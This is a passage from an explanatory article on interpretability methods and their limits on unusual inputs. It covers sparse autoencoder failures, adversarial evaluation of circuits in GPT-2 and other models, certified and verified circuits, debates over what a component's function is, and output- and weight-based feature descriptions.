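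It isn't clear how often this happens in real language models. On eight text classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a Top-K SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe. But these tests used familiar data, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

### Telling an SAE's failure from the model's behaviour

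Researchers can start by comparing the SAE's reconstruction error on the edge input with its usual error. A much larger error means the SAE is missing part of the model's state, so its feature activations are less trustworthy. In the cat example, the error rises from 0 to at least 4 on both edge inputs, whichever SAE the researcher uses.

Suresh and colleagues combine this error with a measure of how surprising the active features are:

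energy = (reconstruction error ÷ median error in training) + sum over features of activation × log((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)

Here *p* is the share of training examples on which the feature is active. A feature active on 1% of them adds about 4.6 per unit of activation, while one active on half of them adds nothing. For the small GPT-2, the average energy was 527.9 on clean stories, 568.7 with typos in half the words, and 600.4 on Shakespeare. Reporting the two parts separately is probably better for checking one feature's response, since a high total could come from either.

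A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that the SAE found the right features. With the three directions at 120 degrees, activations of (1, 1, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) give the same state, so both reconstruct it perfectly. The error also covers the whole state, so it can be small even when the SAE misses the part that matters. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to how useful an SAE is.

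Researchers can also train a second SAE on different data, including text like the edge input, and find the feature that most closely matches the original. If both features respond to the edge input in the same way, the response is less likely to depend on where one SAE set the feature's boundary. If only the original feature responds, the response is more likely to be an artifact of the original SAE.

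SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting weights also learn different features, so researchers should first measure a baseline for how often matched features agree when only the starting weights differ. They should also include only a modest amount of unusual text in the second SAE's training data. If there is a lot of it, the second SAE might learn a separate feature for that text, as the Top-K SAE did for tench, and the original feature's match might stay inactive on it for that reason alone.

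The most direct check is to look for the property in the raw activations. If a probe trained on ordinary data detects the property in the edge input and the SAE feature does not, the activations contain information that the feature misses. The probe's boundary also depends on its training data, so researchers should train several probes on different samples and see whether they agree. Even a reliable probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

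For the living-room feature, researchers could train probes on the raw activations for English sentences and test them on French ones. If the probes detect the French phrase, the model represents something common to both languages that the feature doesn't capture. If they fail, the model may represent the two phrases differently at that layer, and the feature's inactivity on French could accurately reflect the model.

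## What happens when circuits are tested at the edge?

Circuits made of attention heads and neurons don't involve an SAE, so a badly placed SAE boundary can't explain a strange result. But researchers choose a circuit's components by running the model on a narrow set of prompts, and those components may be the right ones only for those prompts.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers pick a task and write a template for it, such as the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, then fill the template from short lists of names, places and objects. They pair each prompt with a corrupted one that has different names, so the original answer no longer follows. They then measure or estimate how much the output changes when one connection between two components carries its value from the corrupted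 prompt. They average this effect over all the prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages, generally just enough of them to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.8:

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) ÷ (full model − baseline)

Each term in the faithfulness score is the margin by which the right answer beats a wrong one. The baseline is that margin when every component carries corrupted values. If the margins are 3.6 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and 0 for the baseline, faithfulness is 0.9.

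Averages can hide failures both when researchers choose a circuit's connections and when they score the circuit. Suppose one connection changes the output by 2 on one prompt in fifty and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.04, so it would rank below a connection that changes every output by 0.1. A circuit that scored 1 on 95 of 100 prompts and −1 on the other five would still average 0.9. Scores can also exceed 1, so prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the full model can offset prompts on which it fails.

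### Searching for a circuit's worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits:

- The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small names the person who receives something, as in the example with Mary and John.
- The greater-than circuit, also in GPT-2 Small, completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year.
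- The docstring circuit, in a four-layer model that has only attention heads, continues a written description of a Python function by naming the next parameter.

For each task, the researchers tested all one million pairings of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts. In each test, the connections inside the circuit carried their normal values, and all the others carried values from the corrupted prompt. They then calculated the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the circuit's. The divergence is zero if the two predictions are identical and grows as the circuit gives less probability to tokens the model rates as likely. If the model gives a token a probability of 100% and the circuit gives it 1%, the divergence is about 4.6.

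The original studies of these circuits restricted which prompts could form a pair. In the indirect-object task, for example, the corrupted sentence kept the same place and object and changed only the names. The table therefore gives results for pairs that follow the original restrictions ("matched") and for pairs that don't ("any").

| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum | Maximum, in standard deviations above the mean |
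|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 5.6 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 15.5 |
| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 5.6 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 9.2 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 3.1 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 8.5 |

An average is not enough to judge a circuit. In the matched results, the indirect-object circuit has a mean divergence of only 0.59, but its worst case is 15 times as large. The greater-than circuit's worst matched divergence is 0.60, about the same as the indirect-object circuit's average. It looks almost as bad as the docstring circuit in the last column only because its divergences vary so little.

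The results for unrestricted pairs need more caution because some are hard to reconcile with the outputs the paper lists beside them. The worst greater-than pair has a divergence of 5.31, yet the model and the circuit both rank "95" first and give similar scores to the next few numbers. A divergence that high should mean a much larger disagreement. The matched divergences don't have this problem, so they are probably better evidence.

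The prompts on which the indirect-object circuit does worst look harmless. On the worst one, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's completion was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". But many of the others involved romantic objects, and the researchers suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts and become active in romantic ones.

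This is only a hypothesis, and the ten worst unrestricted pairs are weak evidence for it. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six use the same sentence, in which Justin gives Erica a kiss. The remaining four pairs involve a basketball. The matched pairs support the hypothesis better. Eight of the ten worst involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these are only three of the eight objects in the dataset. In a typical failure, Jacob gives someone a necklace, the model correctly names Stephen, and the circuit names Jacob. The corrupted sentence in a matched pair also mentions the necklace, so the circuit can't be failing just because the ablation removed that word. When the researchers grouped all the unrestricted pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, but also on some other combinations of object and place.

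The docstring circuit's failures have a different source. Seven of its ten worst unrestricted pairs share one corrupted prompt, a function whose parameters include "file", "filename" and "files". In most of these pairs, the circuit predicted "file", which does not appear in the real prompt. The word came in through the ablation, so something outside the circuit must be able to influence the answer strongly. For the same reason, these failures aren't evidence that the circuit fails on functions with a parameter called "file". In the matched pairs, the circuit usually named a real parameter that the description had already covered, and the researchers could not find a pattern in which prompts caused this.

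The greater-than circuit made no serious mistakes. Even in its ten worst unrestricted pairs, its top answer was the same as the model's. Its worst cases combine a late year, such as 1694, with a corrupted prompt that ends in 01. Nearly all two-digit numbers are greater than 1 but only a few are greater than 94, so any influence from outside the circuit spreads probability over numbers that are too low.

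All of these prompts come from the original templates, so few if any are edge inputs. The circuits failed on unusual prompts within an ordinary set, and they could do worse on prompts with new objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, for example, ask what would happen if a prompt said that Mary had secret plans to give someone an atomic bomb.

Random sampling can't rule out rare failures either, but it can put a limit on how common they are likely to be. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove that if researchers test 1,049 independent pairs, the divergence that 99.5% of them don't exceed has a 95% probability of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. A similar guarantee for the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% probability and a smaller safety margin, takes 31,236 pairs, but no number of random pairs gives a limit on the maximum divergence.

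### Simplifications that work only on familiar data

A circuit leaves out whole components, but researchers also simplify the ones they keep. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified attention head still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

The researchers trained small two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The attention head in the second layer does this by comparing a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key). They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most in a sample of training data, and ran the model with these simplified queries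 and keys.

With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On patterns that had not appeared, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's. A version with eight directions also failed on some strings with 11 or 12 levels of nesting that the original handled correctly. The simplified lists apparently recorded little more than whether a bracket was at an odd or even level, which is often enough for easy strings.

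Another simplification erred the other way. The researchers made the head give all its attention to the single best match instead of spreading it over several. This version matched the original on unseen patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have overestimated how well the original model generalises.

A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified heads matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that seems to do this copying reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. But there was no visible gap on Java code nested more deeply than the training code.

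Friedman and colleagues suggest that a direction can vary little in the training data and still be important for generalising. A connection that matters on one prompt in fifty poses the same problem, since both have small average effects on familiar data. The researchers simplified one head at a time in small models, so their experiments don't show how large the problem is for a whole circuit.

### Different circuits for the same computation

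If researchers find one circuit with ordinary prompts and a different one with unusual prompts, it is tempting to conclude that the model has two mechanisms. A toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows why this doesn't follow. A network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components that compute

*x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₁, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and 0

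The output is the XOR of all six components. The repeated terms cancel, so the output always equals *x*₂. The first component alone gives *x*₂, so it is a perfect circuit. The second and fourth components together also give *x*₂, because *x*₁ XOR (*x*₁ XOR *x*₂) = *x*₂. These two circuits have no components in common, yet both match the full network on every possible input, so no edge input could separate them.

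Something similar seems to happen in real language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. Each prompt listed five random words, a target word and ten more random words, then repeated the first five. The model had to continue with the target. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the Pile and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran circuit discovery three times per condition on five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

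In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands shared on average only 37% of the connections that appeared in either. But two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference between circuits came from the discovery process rather than word frequency.

Connections found in only one condition were also not specialised for it. The researchers started with the connections that all five conditions shared and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. The connections shared by at least three conditions gave nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model except the smallest. The researchers also copied the model's internal state at the last word of one prompt into another prompt, from either the same band or a different one. In the four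 larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between same-band and different-band pairs.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers built a case where they knew one existed. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt says whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, removing attention heads damaged only the copying, and removing MLPs (the other main type of component, which contains the neurons) damaged only the memorised answers. The same discovery method found circuits for the two rules that overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help the models follow the other.

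This is strong evidence that a structural difference alone doesn't show a change of mechanism, but it is weaker evidence about edge inputs because the main analysis left out the rarest band, which had only 97 suitable words. In a separate test of that band in the three largest models, circuits found with more common words lost more accuracy on the rarest words than circuits found with the rarest words lost on more common ones. Word frequency also had at least one real effect, since the models reached their answers in later layers when the words were rarer.

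The study also shows that a lenient test can hide what a circuit lacks. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the discovery method rejected. Tested this way, the connections common to all five conditions were 51 to 99% accurate, depending on the model. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only those connections, accuracy was 12 to 62%.

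### Does a task have only one mechanism?

A faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. The table gives faithfulness scores for circuits that keep 5% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
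|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit seems to contain two mechanisms, although the last row doesn't show this. Of its connections, 15% also appeared in the addition circuit alone, 55% in the entity-binding circuit alone, 28% in both, and 2% in neither.

Even a single task may involve several mechanisms. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as indirect-object sentences with two or three people, and found a circuit for each variant. They then tested pairs of circuits on each other's prompts. In 43 of 136 comparisons across three models, both circuits worked about as well as the circuit found on those prompts. In 86, only one did, and in the other seven, neither did.

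In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Both kinds of question are ordinary, so a circuit can fail on inputs well inside the training distribution if the prompts used to find it were too narrow.

These results are probably consistent with those for word frequency. Rai and colleagues also included a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence, much like the copying task in the frequency study, and all nine comparisons for that task transferred in both directions. Some tasks may have one mechanism and others several, which is a reason to test each task.

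The researchers propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, they list the connections that contribute most to the model's answer, then use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar lists. They find a separate circuit for each group. When they mixed prompts from different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no access to the task labels.

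Within a single task, the method was less reliable. The researchers had to tell the algorithm how many groups to make. In the seven cases where neither circuit had transferred, the algorithm mostly kept the two variants apart, and the resulting circuits showed a clear division in four cases and a weaker one in a fifth. Circuits from random groups showed a division in two of the seven. In the other 129 cases, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It may help suggest which prompts to compare, but the groups do not prove that there are separate mechanisms.

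### What do certified and provable circuits guarantee?

Two methods from 2026 offer mathematical guarantees, but neither guarantee covers edge inputs in general.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that the choice of components is stable. They run an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts or images, leaving out each example with probability *p*. If a component appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, it is certified as in. If it is absent from more than that share, it is certified as out. The final circuit leaves out any undecided components. With 99.9% confidence, a certified decision stays the same after any *r* additions, removals or replacements in the original dataset, where

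*r* = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log *p*, rounded down

In their main vision experiments, *p* is 0.6 and τ is 0.95. The formula then gives 1.17 and *r* is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. Larger datasets gave values of *r* up to 59. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and three image classifiers (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16).

A stable circuit can still be unfaithful. A connection that matters only for a few prompts about kisses might appear in the circuits for some subsets but not others, and the method would then leave it out. The certified circuit could therefore be more stable than the original but fail on the same prompts.

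Anani and colleagues also tested circuits from ResNet-101 on unfamiliar images from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are hard for classifiers. Certified circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 60% for uncertified ones. But the full model was only 7% accurate, so the certified circuits were not reproducing its behaviour. Their task was also easier than the model's. The researchers tested the crocodile circuit only on crocodiles, for example, so it would have scored 100% if it had called every image a crocodile. The results may show that the model contains useful features that other components normally override, but they don't show that the circuits explain the model's answers.

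Hadad and colleagues guarantee faithfulness using a neural network verifier, a program that can prove statements about every input in a region instead of testing a sample. It checks that the outputs of the circuit and the full network never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. One version of the guarantee covers every small change to the pixels of a given set of images. The other keeps the images fixed and covers every value in a range for the components outside the circuit.

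Circuits found by ordinary sampling mostly failed the first test. Only 47% stayed within the tolerance on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 28% on traffic signs, 19% on handwritten digits, and 10% on TaxiNet, another image dataset. The verified circuits all passed, because they were constructed to. They were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 components on CIFAR-10 compared with 16 for the sampled circuits.

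Verifying a circuit for CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes, while sampling took under a second. The method currently works only on small vision networks. The guarantee doesn't cover images outside the chosen regions, and an edge input that combines familiar properties in a new way will usually be outside them.

### Why did the circuit fail?

A circuit may match the model on ordinary prompts but not on an edge input. If researchers have ruled out an artefact of the ablation, the circuit may be incomplete, the model may have switched to another mechanism, or the task may be badly defined.

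Problems with the task are the easiest to check for, because researchers can start by running the full model. If the model can't do the task on the edge input, researchers have no successful behaviour to explain with a circuit. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a version of their copying task in which the target came before the sequence instead of after it. The model never got it right, so they had no reason to look for a circuit.

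A task is also badly defined if its scoring rejects reasonable answers. After "Justin gave a kiss to", the word "her" is as good as "Erica", and GPT-2 ranks "her" second. A test that accepts only the name would count a shift towards "her" as a failure. A task may also group prompts that the model handles in different ways. Questions about the first and eighth objects in a list may be an example. If so, the circuits should fail to transfer even between groups of ordinary prompts.

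If the model can do the task, researchers can find a second circuit using only prompts like the one where the first circuit failed, then test each circuit on the other's prompts. If the new circuit works on both sets and includes most of the old one, the old circuit was probably incomplete. For example, in Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on prompts that add three numbers also worked for two numbers, but one found on prompts that add two did not work for three. If neither circuit works on the other's prompts, the model more likely switched mechanisms. But transfer in only one direction can also mean that two mechanisms partly overlap, so this test isn't always conclusive.

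Removing components gives more direct evidence of which circuit the model uses on an edge input. If the model still relies on the old circuit, removing it should ruin the answer. If the model has switched to a new circuit, removing the old one should do little harm, while removing the new one should ruin the answer on the edge input but not on ordinary prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues used this kind of two-way check to confirm that copying and memorised answers relied on different components. The result can mislead if later components compensate for the removed ones.

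To find what an incomplete circuit is missing, researchers can restore the connections outside it a few at a time and see which ones correct the answer. If those connections correct it only while the original circuit is also present, they probably support that circuit's mechanism rather than form a separate one.

The full model named the right person in all of the worst cases among the sentences about kisses and necklaces, so it could clearly do the task. The circuit might lack components that help with certain objects, or the model might identify the recipient in a different way when the gift is romantic. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that dormant components become active, which fits both explanations. A good first step would be to find a circuit using only sentences about kisses and test it on sentences about drinks and computers.

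## Is a component's function what it does in training or on every possible input?

When GPT-2's indirect-object circuit fails on a sentence about a kiss, the failure counts against an explanation of the circuit only if that explanation was meant to cover such sentences. Some researchers want explanations that hold on any input, because a model's safety depends on what it does outside its training distribution. Others think a component's function is whatever training selected it to do, so an explanation has to hold only on inputs where the component does that job. Two people could therefore agree about every activation and still disagree about whether an explanation is right.

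### The case for explanations that hold on any input

A forum post about one-layer transformers, which are among the simplest language models with attention heads, started a useful discussion of this question. The post argued that researchers can't understand even these models from their weights alone, because what a weight does depends on which tokens appear together. A head divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens it can see, so the tokens compete. Suppose that a head makes related nouns more likely when it attends to a noun, and that it gives each noun a score of 2 and each keyword of the Python programming language a score of 10. (These numbers are invented.) If a text contains one of each, the noun's share of the attention is

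e² ÷ (e² + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.0003

The head therefore does almost nothing with nouns in computer code, although the weights that link each noun to related nouns are the same there as in a news article.

In reply, Chris Olah of Anthropic compared the competing tokens to proteins. A protein that binds tightly to a site can block one that binds less tightly. Biologists could describe this with a table of how tightly each protein binds or a table of which proteins block which others in practice. Suppose that A binds more tightly than B, and B more tightly than C, but B and C never occur in the same cell. The table of blocking has no entry for B and C, but biologists could predict from the table of binding strengths that B would block C if they met. Anyone who knows the binding strengths and which proteins occur together can work out what blocks what in practice, but knowing what blocks what in practice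 isn't enough to work out the binding strengths.

Olah wants the equivalent of the binding strengths mainly for safety. A model in use receives inputs unlike its training data, and some users deliberately look for inputs that make it misbehave. A description of what usually happens may not cover those inputs, or may be wrong about them.

However, Olah concedes that an impartial account of the weights can't tell a useful behaviour from a bug. Researchers can make that distinction only by reference to the training distribution, or to some other data or task. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give a clear example. In their one-layer transformer, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely to come next. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so the connection makes the prediction worse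 whenever it has any effect. The researchers define

helpfulness = average loss without the connection − average loss with it

where the loss measures the model's prediction errors on its training data. The "utions" connection has negative helpfulness, which nobody could tell from its size.

On ordinary text, this connection hardly matters because the rest of the model outweighs it, but it might outweigh the rest on some strange text. In their earlier note on such interference, Olah and colleagues thought that alignment research could probably ignore it, but they were not fully convinced. They also suggested that the feasibility of explaining a whole model, rather than its behaviour on one example at a time, may depend on being able to ignore interference.

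### The case for function as what training selected

Philosophers have a well-known version of this dispute. A frog snaps at any small, dark, moving thing, including a pellet an experimenter throws past it, and philosophers disagree about whether its visual system detects flies, food, or small dark moving things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses the same puzzle for certain neurons that respond to small moving targets. The neurons' activity could represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

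One answer defines the detector's function by its history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleological theories explain what a mental representation means by the functions of the systems that produce or use it. Supporters generally take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, by natural selection or another natural process. On this view, the frog's detector might have the function of finding food, because finding food helped the frog's ancestors survive. The detector then makes a mistake when it causes the frog to snap at a pellet. If its function were to respond to everything it is disposed to respond to, no response could count as a mistake.

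The philosopher Ruth Millikan defends a historical definition of function for a related reason. She argues that definitions that leave out history can't deal properly with things that are unable to perform their function. For instance, a heart too damaged to pump blood still has the function of pumping it.

On this view, the description of a neural network component can leave out many of its failures on strange inputs. If training shaped a unit to detect curves because detecting curves reduced the loss, then "detects curves" is the right description, even if the unit also fires on some optimised noise. The response to noise is a malfunction, and listing every possible malfunction would make the description longer but no more useful for ordinary inputs.

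Some evidence suggests that explanations limited to ordinary data could be much simpler. Turner and colleagues rewrote their small transformer as roughly 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. When they removed the 70% with the least effect on the model's predictions, the loss on new text rose by only about 0.01, compared with the original model's training loss of about 3.33. But the new text came from the same corpus, so this result doesn't show that removing those connections is harmless on unusual text.

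Training also differs from natural selection in ways that weaken the argument. An algorithm adjusts all of a network's weights together, and a response can survive because the training data never penalise it enough. The "utions" connection is part of the trained model even though it only does harm. Researchers therefore can't assume that training selected a component for everything it does.

A deeper problem is that selection may not favour one description over another. If retrievers and floppy ears always appear together in the training data, a unit that detects either one reduces the loss equally well, so there may be no fact about which of the two training selected the unit for. We can still test whether the unit fires on an edge input, such as the toy rabbit from the earlier likelihood-ratio example, even when this can't be determined from the unit's history.

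*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) challenges the assumption that we assign a function to something in order to explain why it is there. Cummins instead defines an item's function as what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Researchers use a similar idea in most circuit studies. They choose a capacity, such as naming the person who receives a gift, and ask what each attention head contributes to it. They don't have to account for every possible input, but they can choose a capacity that a model shows only on unusual inputs, such as complying with a jailbreak.

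Millikan treats both notions as useful in biology and thinks it is pointless to argue about which is the correct analysis of function. That seems right for neural networks too. Researchers need to know how a component helps on the training data to explain why the model has it. But if they want to predict how the model will respond to a jailbreak, they need to know what the component does on jailbreaks, regardless of what training selected it for.

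### How narrow are the prompts?

Much of the forum discussion was about studying a model only on arithmetic, or on sentences from one template. This is more restrictive than studying it on its whole training distribution, because it leaves out nearly everything else the model does as well as inputs beyond that distribution.

Olah describes an early investigation at Anthropic of how language models do arithmetic. It used only arithmetic expressions and quickly turned up interesting patterns and the beginnings of an explanation. The explanation failed when Olah went back to the full training distribution, because all the components that seemed to do arithmetic also did other things, which were often their main function. Olah calls the investigation very casual, so it is weak evidence about how common the problem is. Since ordinary training data were enough to expose the mistake, the example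 supports using a broader sample but doesn't show that researchers need inputs from outside the training distribution.

Testing on a narrow set of prompts is also a problem for someone who defines function by selection, because training adjusts a component according to its effects on all the data. If a head helps with arithmetic in one text out of a thousand and with dates in fifty, dates probably influenced its weights more. A researcher who looked only at arithmetic would get the head's function wrong under either definition.

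The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Olah reluctantly accepts that parts of an explanation may depend on the entire training distribution, if there is a convincing theoretical argument that this captures everything and will generalise. Olah might even prefer studying a toy model trained only on a narrow task to studying a real model on narrow prompts, because superposition in the real model may hide other circuits that become active on broader data.

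Claims about a component's general role also often rest on ordinary data. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "B" followed "A" earlier in a text, the head makes "B" more likely after the next "A". Olah believes that most induction heads mainly do this, and his main evidence is an informal look at their behaviour on many random dataset examples.

Broad data correct some mistakes better than others. Olah distinguishes a component that does several things from one that does a single thing researchers have misdescribed, such as a floppy-ear detector that they took for a golden retriever detector. A random sample of text or images should often reveal several unrelated jobs, because each will produce activations that the description doesn't cover. The mistake about floppy ears could go unnoticed even in a large sample, because golden retrievers have floppy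 ears.

### Describing a feature by its effect on the output

Researchers can reduce their dependence on chosen inputs by looking at what a feature does to the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways of doing this:

- Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final state into a score for every token. An explaining model then reads the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
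- Token change amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random pieces of text, each 32 tokens long. The explaining model reads a list of the tokens whose scores changed most.

For example, one feature activated mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but it made words about war more likely. These facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to guess from either fact alone.

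The researchers compared these descriptions with ones based on top dataset examples, using thousands of features and neurons from four language models. In the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and, separately, two random features. A judge read the three sets of texts and tried to choose the set that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

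Descriptions from top dataset examples generally did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions generally did better on the output test, with differences sometimes as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma 2 2B, combined descriptions beat the best single source by 6 to 10 points. This is good evidence that what activates a feature and how it affects the output are separate questions, and that a description can be accurate about one and poor on the other.

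Neither test settles what the feature does on edge inputs. The input test is lenient, since a description can pass even if two of its five sentences fail to activate the feature. The output test sets the feature to high values, which may produce effects that no ordinary input would.

Output-based descriptions can also suggest inputs that a corpus search missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 1,850 "dead" SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, for which Neuronpedia had no activating text. They wrote sentences from the output-based descriptions and built other prompts from the tokens on the two lists. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the dead features from the residual stream, but for only 9% of those from the MLP layers. So failing to find activating text in a corpus is weak evidence that a feature never activates.

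However, the researchers tried up to 1,600 prompts per feature, and 73% of the revived features responded to a prompt with only two tokens, a marker for the start of the text and one other token. A response to such a short prompt shows that the feature can be activated, but not that it does anything useful on the text the model was trained on.

Vocabulary projection needs no text once the feature's direction is known, but the SAE learned that direction from text. The method captures only a feature's direct effect on the output, so it works less well in early layers, where a feature's influence may depend more on how later layers process it. It also works poorly for properties that no word expresses, such as a token's position.

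### Reading descriptions from weights and circuits

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, try to work out what activates a feature from the model's weights. They use transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a few features at a time. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is

contribution = earlier feature's activation × fixed connection strength

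The activation depends on the input, but the connection strength does not. If the strength is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 3, it adds 1.5 to the later feature's total. Their method, WeightLens, uses the fixed strengths as follows:

1. It compares the feature with every token in the vocabulary and keeps tokens with unusually strong direct connections to it.
2. It finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to the feature, and adds the tokens from their descriptions.
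3. It runs each candidate token through the model and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

The last step matters because some strong connections are noise and others work only in certain contexts. WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. The rest mostly depended on context, so no single token was enough to describe them. Descriptions based on activating examples also did poorly on these features, which suggests they are hard to describe with any current method.

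In tests on Gemma, a language model used feature descriptions to write text that should activate each feature. WeightLens descriptions did as well as or better than descriptions from activating examples on this test, but they did worse on purity because the features responded more to text that didn't match the descriptions. WeightLens often found a real trigger but missed others. Descriptions from a few generated texts were narrow in the same way, although WeightLens starts without any texts.

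WeightLens still needs inputs to check its candidates, and the isolated tokens it uses are unusual inputs. The transcoder's training data also influence which features it has. Using the weights therefore replaces the search through a corpus, but the description still depends on data.

For features that depend on context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens. It starts with texts that activate a feature and traces the activation back through the attention heads to the earlier tokens that contributed most. It hides the other tokens, groups texts in which similar components contributed, and asks a language model to describe each group. It can also trace which next tokens the feature helped produce. For example, one feature in Gemma activated on the word "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect, which the activations alone would not have shown, was to produce phrases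 such as "the basis of" and "based on".

CircuitLens depends on a corpus as much as older methods do. Its best descriptions came from a dataset of 2.3 billion tokens, but those from a dataset of 24 million tokens remained competitive, and some beat ordinary activation-based descriptions that used the larger dataset. Information about the circuit therefore seems to make each example more useful, so researchers need fewer examples. But a circuit that never operates in the corpus can't contribute to the description.

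### Structure in the data and structure in the model

A more radical criticism is that activations are the wrong thing to decompose, because they can have structure the model doesn't use. Suppose a network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and adds them. In its training data, *y* always equals *x*². The network's activations then lie on a curve, and a method that looks for patterns in activations may report the curve as something the network represents, even though the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. An edge input such as *x* = 2 and *y* = 1 would expose the mistake, because the network would output 3, whereas a network that relied on the curve and computed *x* + *x*² would output 6.

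SAEs can introduce a similar error. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn one for each colour and one for each shape, so that two are active for each object, or it could learn one for each kind of object, so that only one is active. SAE training rewards sparsity, so it favours the second solution. The description "blue square" would then match one feature's activity on every object in the data, but that feature would not be a unit that the model computes with.

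One possible solution is to decompose the weights instead, since they determine what the model does with its activations on any input. But weights alone don't show what a component's inputs stand for, and researchers have to know that to describe the component in words. Two classifiers could have identical weights even though one sorts photographs and the other sorts requests to a chatbot, and nobody could tell from the weights whether a mistake would be dangerous.

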